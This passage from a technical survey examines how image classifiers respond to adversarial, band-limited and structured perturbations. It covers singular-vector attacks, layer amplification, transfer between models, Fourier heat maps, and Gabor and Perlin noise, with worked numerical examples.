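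Measuring that worst case requires a separate search for each layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, maximise the response ‖Jₗδ‖ at a chosen layer, using norms for the perturbation and response that may differ. They call the solution a (p, q)-singular vector, where p and q specify the two norms, and p = q = 2 gives the ordinary singular vector v₁. They estimate that storing the full Jacobian for an early layer of VGG-19 and a batch of 64 images would take about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids storing it because it needs only the products of the Jacobian and its transpose with a vector, which standard software computes by automatic differentiation. With an L∞ limit on the perturbation, each iteration ends by taking signs, so the method resembles repeated fast gradient sign steps.

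They stacked the Jacobians of 64 images to find a single perturbation that would disturb a layer on all of them. (Researchers call such a perturbation universal.) They then added it to 50,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ norm of 10 on the 0–255 scale and counted how often the predicted label changed. For VGG-19, the results were:

| Target layer | Singular value | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 785 | 60% |
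| Block 3, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |

The perturbation with the smallest singular value changed the most labels. This mismatch may arise partly because the singular values are not scaled to the size of each layer's normal activations. The directions that most disturb an early layer may also differ from those that affect the label. A later extension, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), adds a limit on the number of input coordinates that may change.

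### Where attacks gain strength inside a network

In an early comparison of adversarial and random perturbations across layers, Liao and colleagues attacked 30 ImageNet images with four gradient sign steps and an L∞ limit of 16. They recorded the relative activation change at each layer of Inception v3, an image classifier. The adversarial perturbation grew as it passed through the network, and by the top layer its relative size was much larger than that of Gaussian noise.

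They discovered this growth while trying to clean attacked images with a denoising network. The denoiser cut the average distance from the original image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet the classifier's accuracy on these images stayed at about 14%. On clean images, the denoiser introduced an error of 0.0150, and accuracy was 75.3%. The two errors were nearly equal in size, so the difference in accuracy must come mostly from their direction.

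Yun and colleagues looked for where in the network this growth happens. They paired each clean image with benign versions (a random crop, a horizontal flip and random noise) and with attacked versions, including fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks. At stage k, which has D activations, d is the squared norm of the change in activations divided by D. The amplification Aₖ is d at the next stage divided by d at stage k, with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. In the running example, Aₖ is essentially the squared gain, which is about 100 along v₁ and about 2 on average for noise.

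The bound for each transition between stages was the mean benign amplification plus three standard deviations. The tests covered 12 combinations of dataset and model, using ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On average, at least one transition exceeded its bound in 3.6% of benign pairs and 87.5% of attacked pairs. In the attacked pairs, the largest Aₖ averaged 70% of the sum over all transitions, and the averages for individual combinations ranged from 51% to 90%.

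The step with the largest amplification varied by dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, it was most often the final step to the class scores in all four networks. On CIFAR-100, it was the step between the last two convolutional stages. On ImageNet, the ResNets showed the same pattern, but the largest amplification in the VGG networks came between the input and the first stage. The largest amplification therefore does not always occur deep in a network, and Yun and colleagues describe their hypothesis as dependent on the setting.

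The evidence that attacks are amplified more than benign changes is stronger than the evidence that their amplification is concentrated in one transition. The paper gives no concentration figure for the benign pairs, so ordinary changes might also have one dominant transition. Summing ratios also exaggerates the largest one. If four transitions have an amplification of 2 and a fifth has 20, the fifth accounts for 71% of the total. Layer width also affects amplification. For a linear step, Aₖ can be as high as σ₁² times the width of the earlier stage divided by the width of the later one. ResNet-18 normally has 512 activations before its class scores, so a perturbation that keeps its norm on the way to 10 scores has an amplification of about 51. This may help explain why the final step dominated on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but not on CIFAR-100.

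The benign comparison also did not control for perturbation size. Crops and flips usually change far more of an image than an attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, and a network trained to be invariant to them will reduce their effect. Comparing each attack with noise of the same norm would show more directly how much of the amplification comes from the perturbation's direction.

### Whether a perturbation carries over to another model

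McNeal and Ratan Murty studied 14 pretrained networks that, with a linear readout, predict the responses of human visual areas in brain scans. They also tested versions of one architecture that earlier researchers had made robust by training them on adversarial images. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that most changed the predicted response within an L2 limit of 5, equivalent to about 3 steps per pixel on the 0–255 scale. These perturbations sharply shifted the standard models' predictions. As a matched control, the researchers shuffled the same perturbation values into a random arrangement, which leaves the norm unchanged, and the shuffled perturbations had little effect. The study did not measure people's brain responses to the perturbed images.

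They then applied each model's perturbation to the other models, using a single gradient step to isolate the most sensitive direction. Perturbations from standard models had little effect on the other models, and the top singular vectors of different standard models had cosines near zero. In the running example, suppose a second layer has the same singular values but a v₁ perpendicular to the first layer's. The first layer's worst perturbation then has a gain of 1 in the second layer, less than the 1.41 of random noise.

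At the same size, perturbations from the robust models transferred somewhat better than those from the standard models, but still had less effect than on their own model. They transferred reliably only when McNeal and Ratan Murty enlarged each perturbation until it produced a fixed effect on its own model. Robust models needed much larger perturbations than standard models to reach that effect, so the fixed-effect comparison favours them. These larger perturbations visibly changed the image, for example making it look more or less like a face. Random noise of the same size had less effect, so size does not explain all of the transfer.

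Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar asymmetry in 2014. Their original network misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples made with their adversarially trained network, which misclassified 19.6% of those made with the original. The original network was also much easier to fool overall, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap reflects perturbations that transfer better or just a weaker target.

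Universal perturbations can transfer much better. In Khrulkov and Oseledets's tests on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, a perturbation made for one network changed between 38% and 60% of labels in another. The VGG-19 perturbation changed 60% of VGG-16's labels, while VGG-16's own changed 52%. These perturbations could be up to three times as long as McNeal and Ratan Murty's. They also had to work on many images at once, which probably favours features that networks share, such as responses to edges. A search on a single image has no such constraint, and Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, note that the perturbation it finds can "overfit" and work only on that image. Estimating a network's typical worst-case sensitivity therefore requires repeating the search on many inputs and reporting how the results vary.

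## Frequency filters and band-limited noise

A perturbation confined to one frequency band changes the input only along a group of directions chosen in advance. The experimenter knows what each group looks like, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of an adversarial attack. The drawback is that the direction the network is most sensitive to may be a mixture of several groups.

### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

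Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image, often measured in cycles per image. A slow fade from bright sky to dark ground has a low frequency, and the weave of a cloth has a high one. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency an image contains. For an image with M rows and N columns, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write it as

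F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

where x(m, n) is the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n, u and v count cycles down and across the image, and i is √−1.

In an image of two rows and two columns, the exponential is always 1 or −1, so each coefficient is just a sum or difference of pixels. Take an image with the values 9 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 1 in the bottom row:

| Frequency (u, v) | Calculation | F(u, v) | Length of component |
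|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | sum of all pixels | 22 | 11 |
| (0, 1) | left column minus right column | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | top row minus bottom row | 10 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | one diagonal minus the other | −2 | 1 |

The transform loses no information, so the pixels can be recovered from the coefficients. The top-left pixel, for example, is (22 + 6 + 10 − 2)/4 = 9. The last column gives the L2 norm of each component as a pattern of pixels, which is |F| divided by √(MN). The squares of these norms add up to 156, and so do the squares of the four pixels. This equality, known as Parseval's theorem, holds for images of any size, so we can compute a perturbation's L2 norm from either its pixels or its frequencies.

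In larger images the coefficients are complex numbers, and their angles (phases) record where the bright and dark bands fall. Most coefficients come in mirrored pairs, and each pair describes one sinusoid. An image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles across, since a cycle needs at least one bright and one dark pixel. Researchers usually draw the spectrum with the lowest frequencies at the centre, but most software stores them in the corners, so a filter designed for one layout removes the wrong frequencies in the other.

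The transform is a rotation of the input space, apart from a scale factor, so Gaussian noise with independent pixels has the same average energy at every frequency.

### Removing a band and adding noise to it

A low-pass filter sets every coefficient above a cut-off frequency to zero and transforms the result back into an image, which blurs it. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail. Cut-offs are not always comparable between papers because filters can differ in shape. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues keep a square region of the spectrum in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), while Chen and colleagues keep a circular one.

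To add energy in a band, the experimenter filters random noise instead of the image, rescales the noise to a chosen norm and adds it to the intact image. Low-frequency noise gently changes the brightness of whole regions, and high-frequency noise looks like fine grain, as the examples in *The Shape of Events* (2026) illustrate.

Removing a frequency band and adding noise within it both produce an input x + δ. When a band is removed, δ is the negative of the image's content in that band, so the response measures how much the network relies on that content. Added noise is independent of the image, and the response to it measures how easily noise in the band disturbs the network. A photograph may have so little energy at the highest frequencies that removing it has almost no effect, even if the network reacts strongly to noise there.

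In the running example, suppose a band covers 20 of the 100 dimensions. If the band contains the sensitive direction v₁, noise confined to the band has a mean squared gain of (100 + 19)/20 = 5.95, or a root-mean-square gain of 2.44. The root-mean-square gain is 1 if the band doesn't contain v₁, and 1.41 for noise over all 100 dimensions.

Suppose the image's own content in the sensitive band has norm 3. Removing it changes the layer's output by 30 if the content lies along v₁, but only by 3 if it is perpendicular to v₁. Added noise of norm 3 typically changes the output by about 7.3 in either case. Removal can therefore look more or less harmful than addition, even when the band and norm are the same. The two methods also give different results in people, as Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) note in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

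Training a network on filtered images tests whether the remaining frequency band contains enough information for the task. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on severely filtered images. Accuracy exceeded 30% on low-pass images that looked like simple globs of colour, and reached about 50% on high-pass images whose content was nearly invisible to people. A network can therefore learn from either band alone, but these results do not measure how much a network trained on unfiltered images uses each band.

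### Why equal cut-offs are unequal doses

Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found most of the energy at low frequencies. Removing coefficients from a low band therefore changes an image much more than removing the same number from a high band. In the four-pixel example, removing the (1, 0) component is a perturbation of norm 5, and removing the (1, 1) component is one of norm 1. If removing the (1, 0) component harms a network more, the reason may simply be that the perturbation is larger.

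Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, correct for this by weakening each band until the filtered image reaches a set root-mean-square error (RMSE) from the original. The RMSE is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so equal RMSE means equal norm. In the four-pixel image, weakening the (1, 0) component by 20% gives the same RMSE as removing the (1, 1) component. A filter can't remove more energy than a band contains, so the band with the least energy sets the largest RMSE at which all bands can be compared.

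Added noise needs rescaling too. Many experiments use bands one octave wide, where the highest frequency is twice the lowest. Each octave contains about four times as many coefficients as the one below it, so without rescaling, the norm of filtered Gaussian noise roughly doubles from each octave to the next.

Even at equal norms, noise in different frequency bands differs in size relative to the image content in each band. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness*, compare the signal-to-noise ratios of image features under several perturbations, including white noise and gradient attacks. The ratios are higher at low frequencies, so a growing perturbation overwhelms the high-frequency features first. Equal norms are right for comparing gains, but a network that fails under high-frequency noise may have lost a faint signal without amplifying the noise.

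Clipping is a further problem, because cutting off pixel values below black or above white changes the noise and spreads some of its energy into other bands. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by reducing their images to 20% of the original contrast. But unless they also normalised the pixel values, only 20 of their 76 networks scored above 50% on the low-contrast images, even without noise.

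### The Fourier heat map

Instead of testing a few broad bands, Yin and colleagues test every frequency separately and draw the results as a grid:

1. For each frequency (i, j), they construct a basis image Uᵢⱼ with norm 1. Its Fourier transform is zero except at that frequency and its mirror image, so it is a single sinusoid.
2. They add it to each test image X, giving X + r·v·Uᵢⱼ. The number v sets the norm of the perturbation, and r is 1 or −1 at random. In colour images they perturb each channel independently.
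3. They run the network on the perturbed images and record its error rate.
4. They colour cell (i, j) of the grid by that error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

On CIFAR-10 they used v = 4 and 1,000 random test images. The grid has 1,024 cells, but mirrored pairs leave only 514 distinct frequencies, so one map takes about half a million forward passes. On ImageNet they used v = 15.7 and the whole validation set, and plotted the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies. In both cases, a normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. (They also mapped networks trained on noisy or adversarial images, which traded robustness in one band for robustness in another.)

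These are large perturbations. If each colour channel receives the full norm of 4, the root-mean-square change is 4/32 = 0.125 per pixel, or about 32 steps on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 often change each pixel by at most 8 steps. The map of error rates may therefore differ from a map of the network's response to tiny changes.

The same method works for a single layer. An appendix to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* replaces the error rate with the average norm of the change in the layer's output,

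Zₕ[i, j] = (1/n) Σ ‖zₕ(X) − zₕ(X + r·v·Uᵢⱼ)‖,

where zₕ is the output of layer h and the sum runs over n images. Yin and colleagues draw this map for the first convolution, three later blocks and the class scores of a CIFAR-10 network. The first-layer map is the simplest to interpret. A convolution is linear, so if no activation function follows it, the change is the same for every image and a single image is enough.

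For small v, each cell of a layer's map is v times the gain along one Fourier direction. Averaging the squared gains over a complete set of Fourier directions, with both phases at each frequency, gives the mean squared gain for Gaussian noise. The map therefore adds to a Gaussian noise test only by showing differences between cells, which a single average discards. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) scores training methods by averaging the loss of performance over all frequencies.

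A map can be flat even when the layer has a highly sensitive direction. If v₁ in the running example coincides with one Fourier direction, that direction's cell has a gain of 10 and the other 99 have a gain of 1. If v₁ is instead an equal mixture of all 100 Fourier directions, every cell has a gain of 1.41. The layer has the same singular values in both cases, but the second map doesn't show the gain of 10.

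### Sensitive bands depend on the dataset

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, drew heat maps for two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Images in both sets are 32 pixels wide. They set v = 4 and tested 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly, so every error came from the perturbation. Both networks were sensitive to low-frequency noise, but only the CIFAR-10 network was also sensitive to high-frequency noise.

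As the low-pass filter became stricter, accuracy fell more slowly on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, but with high-pass filters it fell more slowly on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the spectra of the images, since the average SVHN spectrum has a narrow peak at low frequencies and the average CIFAR-10 spectrum is broader.

The comparison is weakened by Bernhard and colleagues' use of different architectures, a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a network modelled on VGG for SVHN. However, they also trained networks on low-pass filtered versions of CIFAR-10, and the stricter the filter, the less sensitive the networks became to high-frequency noise. Training data can evidently change which frequency bands a network is sensitive to.

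In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on three datasets, randomly deleting 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum during training, and then tested them on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and 35% on ImageNet. A heat map made on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to a network trained on another, even when the architecture is the same.

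### Contrast sensitivity in people and models

Vision researchers have long used band-limited noise to find which frequencies people need to recognise things. Subramanian and colleagues applied one of their methods, critical band masking, to 14 people and 76 networks. Both sorted greyscale photographs into 16 categories while noise covered one octave at a time. For each of seven octaves, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, and fitted a bell curve to the results.

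People were sensitive to a band one octave wide. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies that hardly affected people still caused the networks to make errors. The individual widths are rough estimates, because each combination of octave and noise strength had only about 31 images and the threshold could take only five values.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues put a simpler task to multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. They showed eight open-source models images containing nothing but noise from one frequency band and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. The models came from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Magma families and had roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each frequency, the researchers varied the contrast c in 160 steps from 0 to 0.8 and fitted the share of "yes" answers with the curve

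P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β),

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P reaches 50%, and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold. A model that needs a contrast of 0.05 thus has a sensitivity of 20.

Human sensitivity peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5VL-7B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5VL-3B. Most of the mismatch in overall level came from low frequencies, where the models tended to be less sensitive than people. The researchers used 25 wordings of the question, and the InternVL2.5 models' answers depended heavily on the wording. The fitted curve assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image, so a model inclined to answer "yes" would look more sensitive than it is.

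The study then tested whether these curves predict errors in a different task, classifying photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes. The researchers either weakened one frequency band of each photograph or added noise in that band, keeping the RMSE constant across bands. For both models shown, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where sensitivity peaked. Adding noise also reduced accuracy more than removing content did. Because the perturbations had equal RMSE, their size can't explain either result. But two models from one family, both with sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies, are limited evidence for a general rule.

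Other tests of vision-language models show less dependence on frequency, or a different pattern. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that low-pass, high-pass and full-spectrum noise each changed roughly half of a model's predictions. However, the noise formula does not rescale the noise after filtering, so the three kinds probably had different norms. If so, the similar rates of change do not imply that the model is equally sensitive to all three.

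Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, use a model's attention to try to predict which frequency bands it is sensitive to. They record how much attention the words of a question direct to each part of the image and compute the spectrum of that attention map. They then multiply this spectrum band by band with the spectrum of an image corruption and add up the products to get a score for how much the answer should change. In three of their four experiments on Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, high-frequency corruptions changed the answers least. Corruptions such as blur and JPEG compression differ in total energy as well as in frequency, so part of this effect may come from the difference in energy.

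The same paper also shows that a model's sensitivity to an image perturbation can depend on the accompanying text. Padding a question with polite filler reduced the variance of the answer's response to corruption by 70–81% in the 8-billion-parameter models, so a frequency profile measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that, for a normally trained network, the energy was roughly uniform across frequencies. Bernhard and colleagues also found a fairly uniform spectrum on this dataset. Such perturbations have far more high-frequency energy than natural images but no more than Gaussian noise, so whether they count as "high-frequency" depends on the comparison. For a network trained on adversarial examples, Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations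 shifted towards low frequencies. Many researchers had assumed that adversarial perturbations consist of high-frequency noise, and some had proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail.

Summing a perturbation's power around rings of equal frequency can exaggerate the high frequencies, because a ring with twice the radius contains about twice as many coefficients. Even white noise would produce a rising curve. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, plotted adversarial perturbations for ImageNet classifiers this way and found that the power rose towards the high frequencies. Differences between networks on the same plot are more informative than this rise.

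Maiya and colleagues argued in 2021 that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on the dataset. They computed the gradient of the network's top score with respect to the perturbation and averaged its spectrum over each validation set. The gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They then restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against a normal network, but low-frequency attacks did against an adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training reduced the damage at all frequencies without reversing the trend across them.

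Their attacks under an L∞ limit were not perfectly confined to the intended frequencies, because the final step takes the sign of each pixel's change, which moves some energy into higher frequencies. They report similar behaviour with an L2 limit, which does not have this problem.

Sensitivity to different frequencies also depends on architecture. Using CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They then passed the attacked images through a low-pass filter and gradually raised the cut-off. At the lowest cut-offs, the convolutional networks were about as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Their accuracy on attacked images climbed to about 40% as image detail returned, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation came back. The transformers were already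 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at the lowest cut-offs, and their accuracy on attacked images began to fall at low and middle frequencies.

Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between architectures on TinyImageNet. Maiya and colleagues found that a convolutional network on that dataset was most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests measure different things. Filtering a finished attack shows which part of that perturbation did the damage, while an attack confined to one band can use its whole size limit there.

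In the running example, suppose half of v₁'s squared length lies in a low band and half in a high band. An unrestricted attack of norm 1 follows v₁ and changes the output by 10. If we filter out its high-frequency half, the remaining perturbation has a norm of 0.71 and changes the output by about 5.0. An attack of norm 1 confined to the low band from the start changes the output by 7.1. The filtered attack therefore understates the layer's vulnerability to low frequencies.

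The same reasoning counts against filtering as a defence. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing the middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable, but they measured their 40% accuracy against attacks designed without the filter. Yin and colleagues point out that a normally trained network makes errors under noise at almost every frequency, so an attacker who searches the low frequencies should easily find errors there.

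The spectrum of an attack also does not show why a network is vulnerable. Shao and colleagues studied networks trained to match recordings from the human visual system, along with control networks. Networks were more robust when more of the attack's power fell between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a rank correlation of 0.98. To test whether this band caused the robustness, they trained new networks on images with the phases of all other frequencies scrambled. These networks relied more on the band but became less robust. Training that favoured low frequencies shifted the attack spectrum much more than matching the brain recordings had, but improved robustness only modestly.

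## Sinusoids, Gabor noise and other structured patterns

A frequency band contains many directions in input space, whereas a structured pattern, such as a set of diagonal stripes, covers one direction or a small group of similar ones. The experimenter generates the pattern from a formula with a few parameters, without drawing each pixel independently, as in white noise, or optimising the perturbation on the network. Some patterns use randomness, but only to position their features.

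### How to make the patterns

The simplest pattern is a sinusoid. At the pixel in row m and column n, its value is

δ(m, n) = A sin(2π(n cos ω + m sin ω)/λ + φ),

where A is the amplitude and λ the wavelength in pixels, so the frequency is 1/λ cycles per pixel. The angle ω sets the orientation (ω = 0 gives vertical stripes), and the phase φ slides the stripes sideways.

A checkerboard alternates between A and −A from one pixel to the next. This is the highest frequency an image can hold in both directions, and corresponds to the (1, 1) component of the four-pixel image in the previous section. Larger squares lower the main frequency, but their sharp edges add higher ones. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Mu, Sun et al., 2026) combines a 2 × 2 checkerboard with random Gaussian strengths. If each block of four pixels gets one strength, the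 noise spans only a quarter of the input dimensions.

Perlin noise comes from computer graphics, where artists use it for clouds and wood grain. The method lays a coarse grid over the image and gives each grid point a random unit vector. For each pixel, it computes the dot product of each of the four surrounding grid points' vectors with the offset from that point to the pixel. It then blends the four results with the weight function s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t runs from 0 to 1 across a grid cell. The slope of s is zero at both ends, so the cells join without visible seams.

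Adding copies of the noise at successively doubled frequencies, called octaves, gives finer detail. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) describes the usual method, which weights each octave in inverse proportion to its frequency. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) weights the octaves equally and passes the sum through a sine function, which turns smooth variations into sharp bands.

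Gabor noise is a sum of small striped patches, called Gabor kernels, at random positions. Each kernel is a sinusoid that fades out from its centre:

g(m, n) = exp(−πa²(m² + n²)) cos(2π(n cos ω + m sin ω)/λ).

The parameter a controls the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the kernel. When a is small, the patch spans many stripes and is nearly a pure sinusoid, while a large a limits it to a stripe or two with a wide range of frequencies and orientations.

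| Pattern | Orientation | Frequency | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | ω | 1/λ | a single frequency |
| Checkerboard | fixed | size of the squares | wider for larger squares |
| Perlin noise | no single orientation | grid spacing | number of octaves |
| Gabor noise | ω | 1/λ | a |

### Why a pattern can do more than white noise

A convolutional layer computes the dot product of a small filter with the image at every position. In networks trained on photographs, many first-layer filters resemble oriented edges and gratings, so a grating with the right orientation and wavelength matches the same filter all over the image.

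Suppose a filter of n pixels is a grating with amplitude 1 and a whole number of cycles, so its norm is √(n/2). White noise with a root-mean-square value of s per pixel produces a root-mean-square response of s√(n/2), because the contributions of different pixels have random signs and mostly cancel. A matching grating with amplitude s produces a response of sn/2, because the contributions add up. For a 7 × 7 filter, the response to the grating is about five times as large as the response to the noise.

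This advantage applies to one filter, and filters tuned to other gratings will respond weakly to the same pattern. If a layer's filters covered all frequencies equally, its total gain would be the same for every sinusoid and for white noise. A pattern therefore outperforms noise only if the network amplifies some frequencies more than others.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, proved that in a stack of convolutions without activation functions, the most sensitive direction v₁ can be a single Fourier wave with a fixed mix of colour channels. This is because shifting a sinusoid only changes its phase, so a convolution turns it into another sinusoid of the same frequency and doesn't mix different frequencies. The proof assumes that filters move one pixel at a time and that the image wraps around at its edges. If a filter skips pixels,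 v₁ can mix several frequencies, up to four when the filter moves two pixels at a time.

Real networks have activation functions, which mix frequencies, so the theorem gives only a hypothesis about them. Tsuzuku and Sato tested it by trying waves of each frequency and choosing the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 10/255, such waves changed 51–82% of predicted labels in four convolutional networks, compared with 5–8% for random noise. Changing a single pixel by the full brightness range changed almost no labels. That change has an L2 norm of at most 1.7, and the wave has one of about 1.5, so size does not explain the difference.

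On ImageNet, a single wave used for all images and all four networks changed 35–50% of labels at the same limit, while random noise changed 8–12%. Universal perturbations that earlier researchers had optimised using a network's own parameters changed 46–65%.

A fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, showed no comparable sensitive frequencies on most datasets. This supports the explanation based on convolution. But three of the four convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits changed fewer than 0.5% of their labels even at 30/255, so convolution alone does not make a network vulnerable. The explanation also depends on pixels having neighbours, so it does not extend to a sinusoid added to a language model's weight matrix (discussed in a later section), where there is no sliding filter for the sinusoid to match.

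### Two early studies of procedural noise

In 2019, Co and colleagues tested Gabor noise on three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They generated 1,000 patterns with random parameters and added each to 5,000 images, with an L∞ limit of 12 on the 0–255 scale. For each pattern, they reported sensitivity, which is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the images, and evasion, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes.

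| Network | Median sensitivity, Gabor | Median sensitivity, random | Median evasion, Gabor | Median evasion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 31.8% | 11.8% | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.7% | 19.3% | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| VGG-19 | 39.1% | 13.9% | 55.5% | 21.0% |

The random noise changed every pixel value by +12 or −12, which gives the largest L2 norm possible within the limit. The L2 norm of the Gabor patterns was therefore no larger than that of the noise, so their greater effect must come from their structure. VGG-19 was the network most sensitive to Gabor noise, while ResNet-50 was the most sensitive to random noise.

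Different draws of random noise had almost the same effect. On VGG-19, the middle half of the draws had evasion rates between 20.8% and 21.3%, while the middle half of the Gabor patterns ranged from 49.3% to 61.5%. The effect of Gabor noise varied even more from image to image than from pattern to pattern. A quarter of the images changed label under at least 90% of the Gabor patterns, and another quarter under at most 18%.

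In the larger 2018 study, Co and colleagues tested 1,000 Gabor patterns, 1,000 Perlin patterns and 10,000 random ones on five ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 16. On Inception v3, the median evasion rate was 27.0% for random noise, 49.1% for Gabor noise and 57.7% for Perlin noise. These rates count every wrong label, and the network already mislabeled 22.3% of clean images. Random noise therefore added about 5 percentage points of error, Gabor noise 27 and Perlin noise 35.

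They also computed, for each image, the share of noise patterns that caused the network to misclassify it. Within each network, the shares for Gabor and Perlin noise had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 across images, so the two kinds of noise affected largely the same images. Both may exploit the same features of the network. The correlation could also arise because images close to a decision boundary change label under many kinds of perturbation, and because images that the network misclassifies when clean usually count as errors under both. Repeating the calculation on only the images that the network classifies correctly when clean, and including random noise, would help test these explanations.

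The effect of wavelength differed between the studies. In the 2018 study, the Gabor patterns had wavelengths up to the width of the image, and longer wavelengths caused more errors on all five classifiers, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.90. In the 2019 study, the correlation was weak for Inception v3 and absent for ResNet-50, but λ ranged only from 1.5 to 9. (The 2019 paper calls λ a frequency, but an image cannot contain 1.5 cycles per pixel, so the values are probably wavelengths.) The narrower range may be enough to explain the disagreement. Orientation had little effect in either study.

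Both papers suggest that the patterns work by matching the filters in a network's early layers. Their evidence is mostly visual. Gabor kernels look like first-layer filters, and the patterns look like the universal perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed for early layers. In 2019, Co and colleagues left measuring hidden layers to future work.

### A pattern is a hypothesis

Choosing a pattern amounts to guessing what the network responds to. In the 100-input example, suppose again that v₁ is a sinusoid, so that this sinusoid has a gain of 10 and all the others have a gain of 1. A Gabor pattern that spreads its squared length equally over four perpendicular waves, one of which is v₁, has a squared cosine of 0.25 with v₁ and a gain of

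√(1 + 99 × 0.25) = √25.75 ≈ 5.07.

An experimenter who tried only one of the other sinusoids would find a weaker response than to white noise and miss the sensitive direction. A null result shows only that the guess about that pattern was wrong, since the rest of the input space remains untested.

Null results narrow down the direction of v₁, but slowly. If 50 perpendicular patterns all have a gain of 1, v₁ must lie in the remaining 50 dimensions. White noise confined to those dimensions would still have a root-mean-square gain of only about 1.73, or √(149/50).

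In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) subtracted a multiple of each image's edge map, reasoning that edges resemble the gradients an attack would use. At equal L2 norm, the edge map caused fewer label changes than noise in VGG-13, about as many in ResNet-50 and slightly more in Inception v3. The comparison is flawed because the noise was itself structured. They subtracted the absolute value of Gaussian noise, and about 64% of its squared norm is a uniform darkening of the image.

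A network's weak response to white noise is poor evidence that it will respond weakly to patterned noise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* reports that one training method in its 2026 comparison handled Gaussian noise relatively well but was poorly suited to Perlin noise. The paper suggests this is because the method doesn't capture correlations between distant pixels.

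### From one pattern to a sensitivity map

A parameter sweep tests many patterns rather than a single guess. The experimenter varies frequency and orientation over a grid, keeps the norm constant, and plots the response at each grid point. The Fourier heat map in the previous section is such a sweep over sinusoids.

If v₁ is a single sinusoid, a sweep that tests every second frequency can miss it entirely. Wide-bandwidth Gabor patterns overlap, so a coarser grid is enough, but the peak on the map is lower, at 5.07 instead of 10 in the example above. Grid spacing matters less for convolutional networks. Tsuzuku and Sato trained layers with 3 × 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one frequency, and found that the layers also responded strongly to nearby frequencies, because such small filters cannot separate them.

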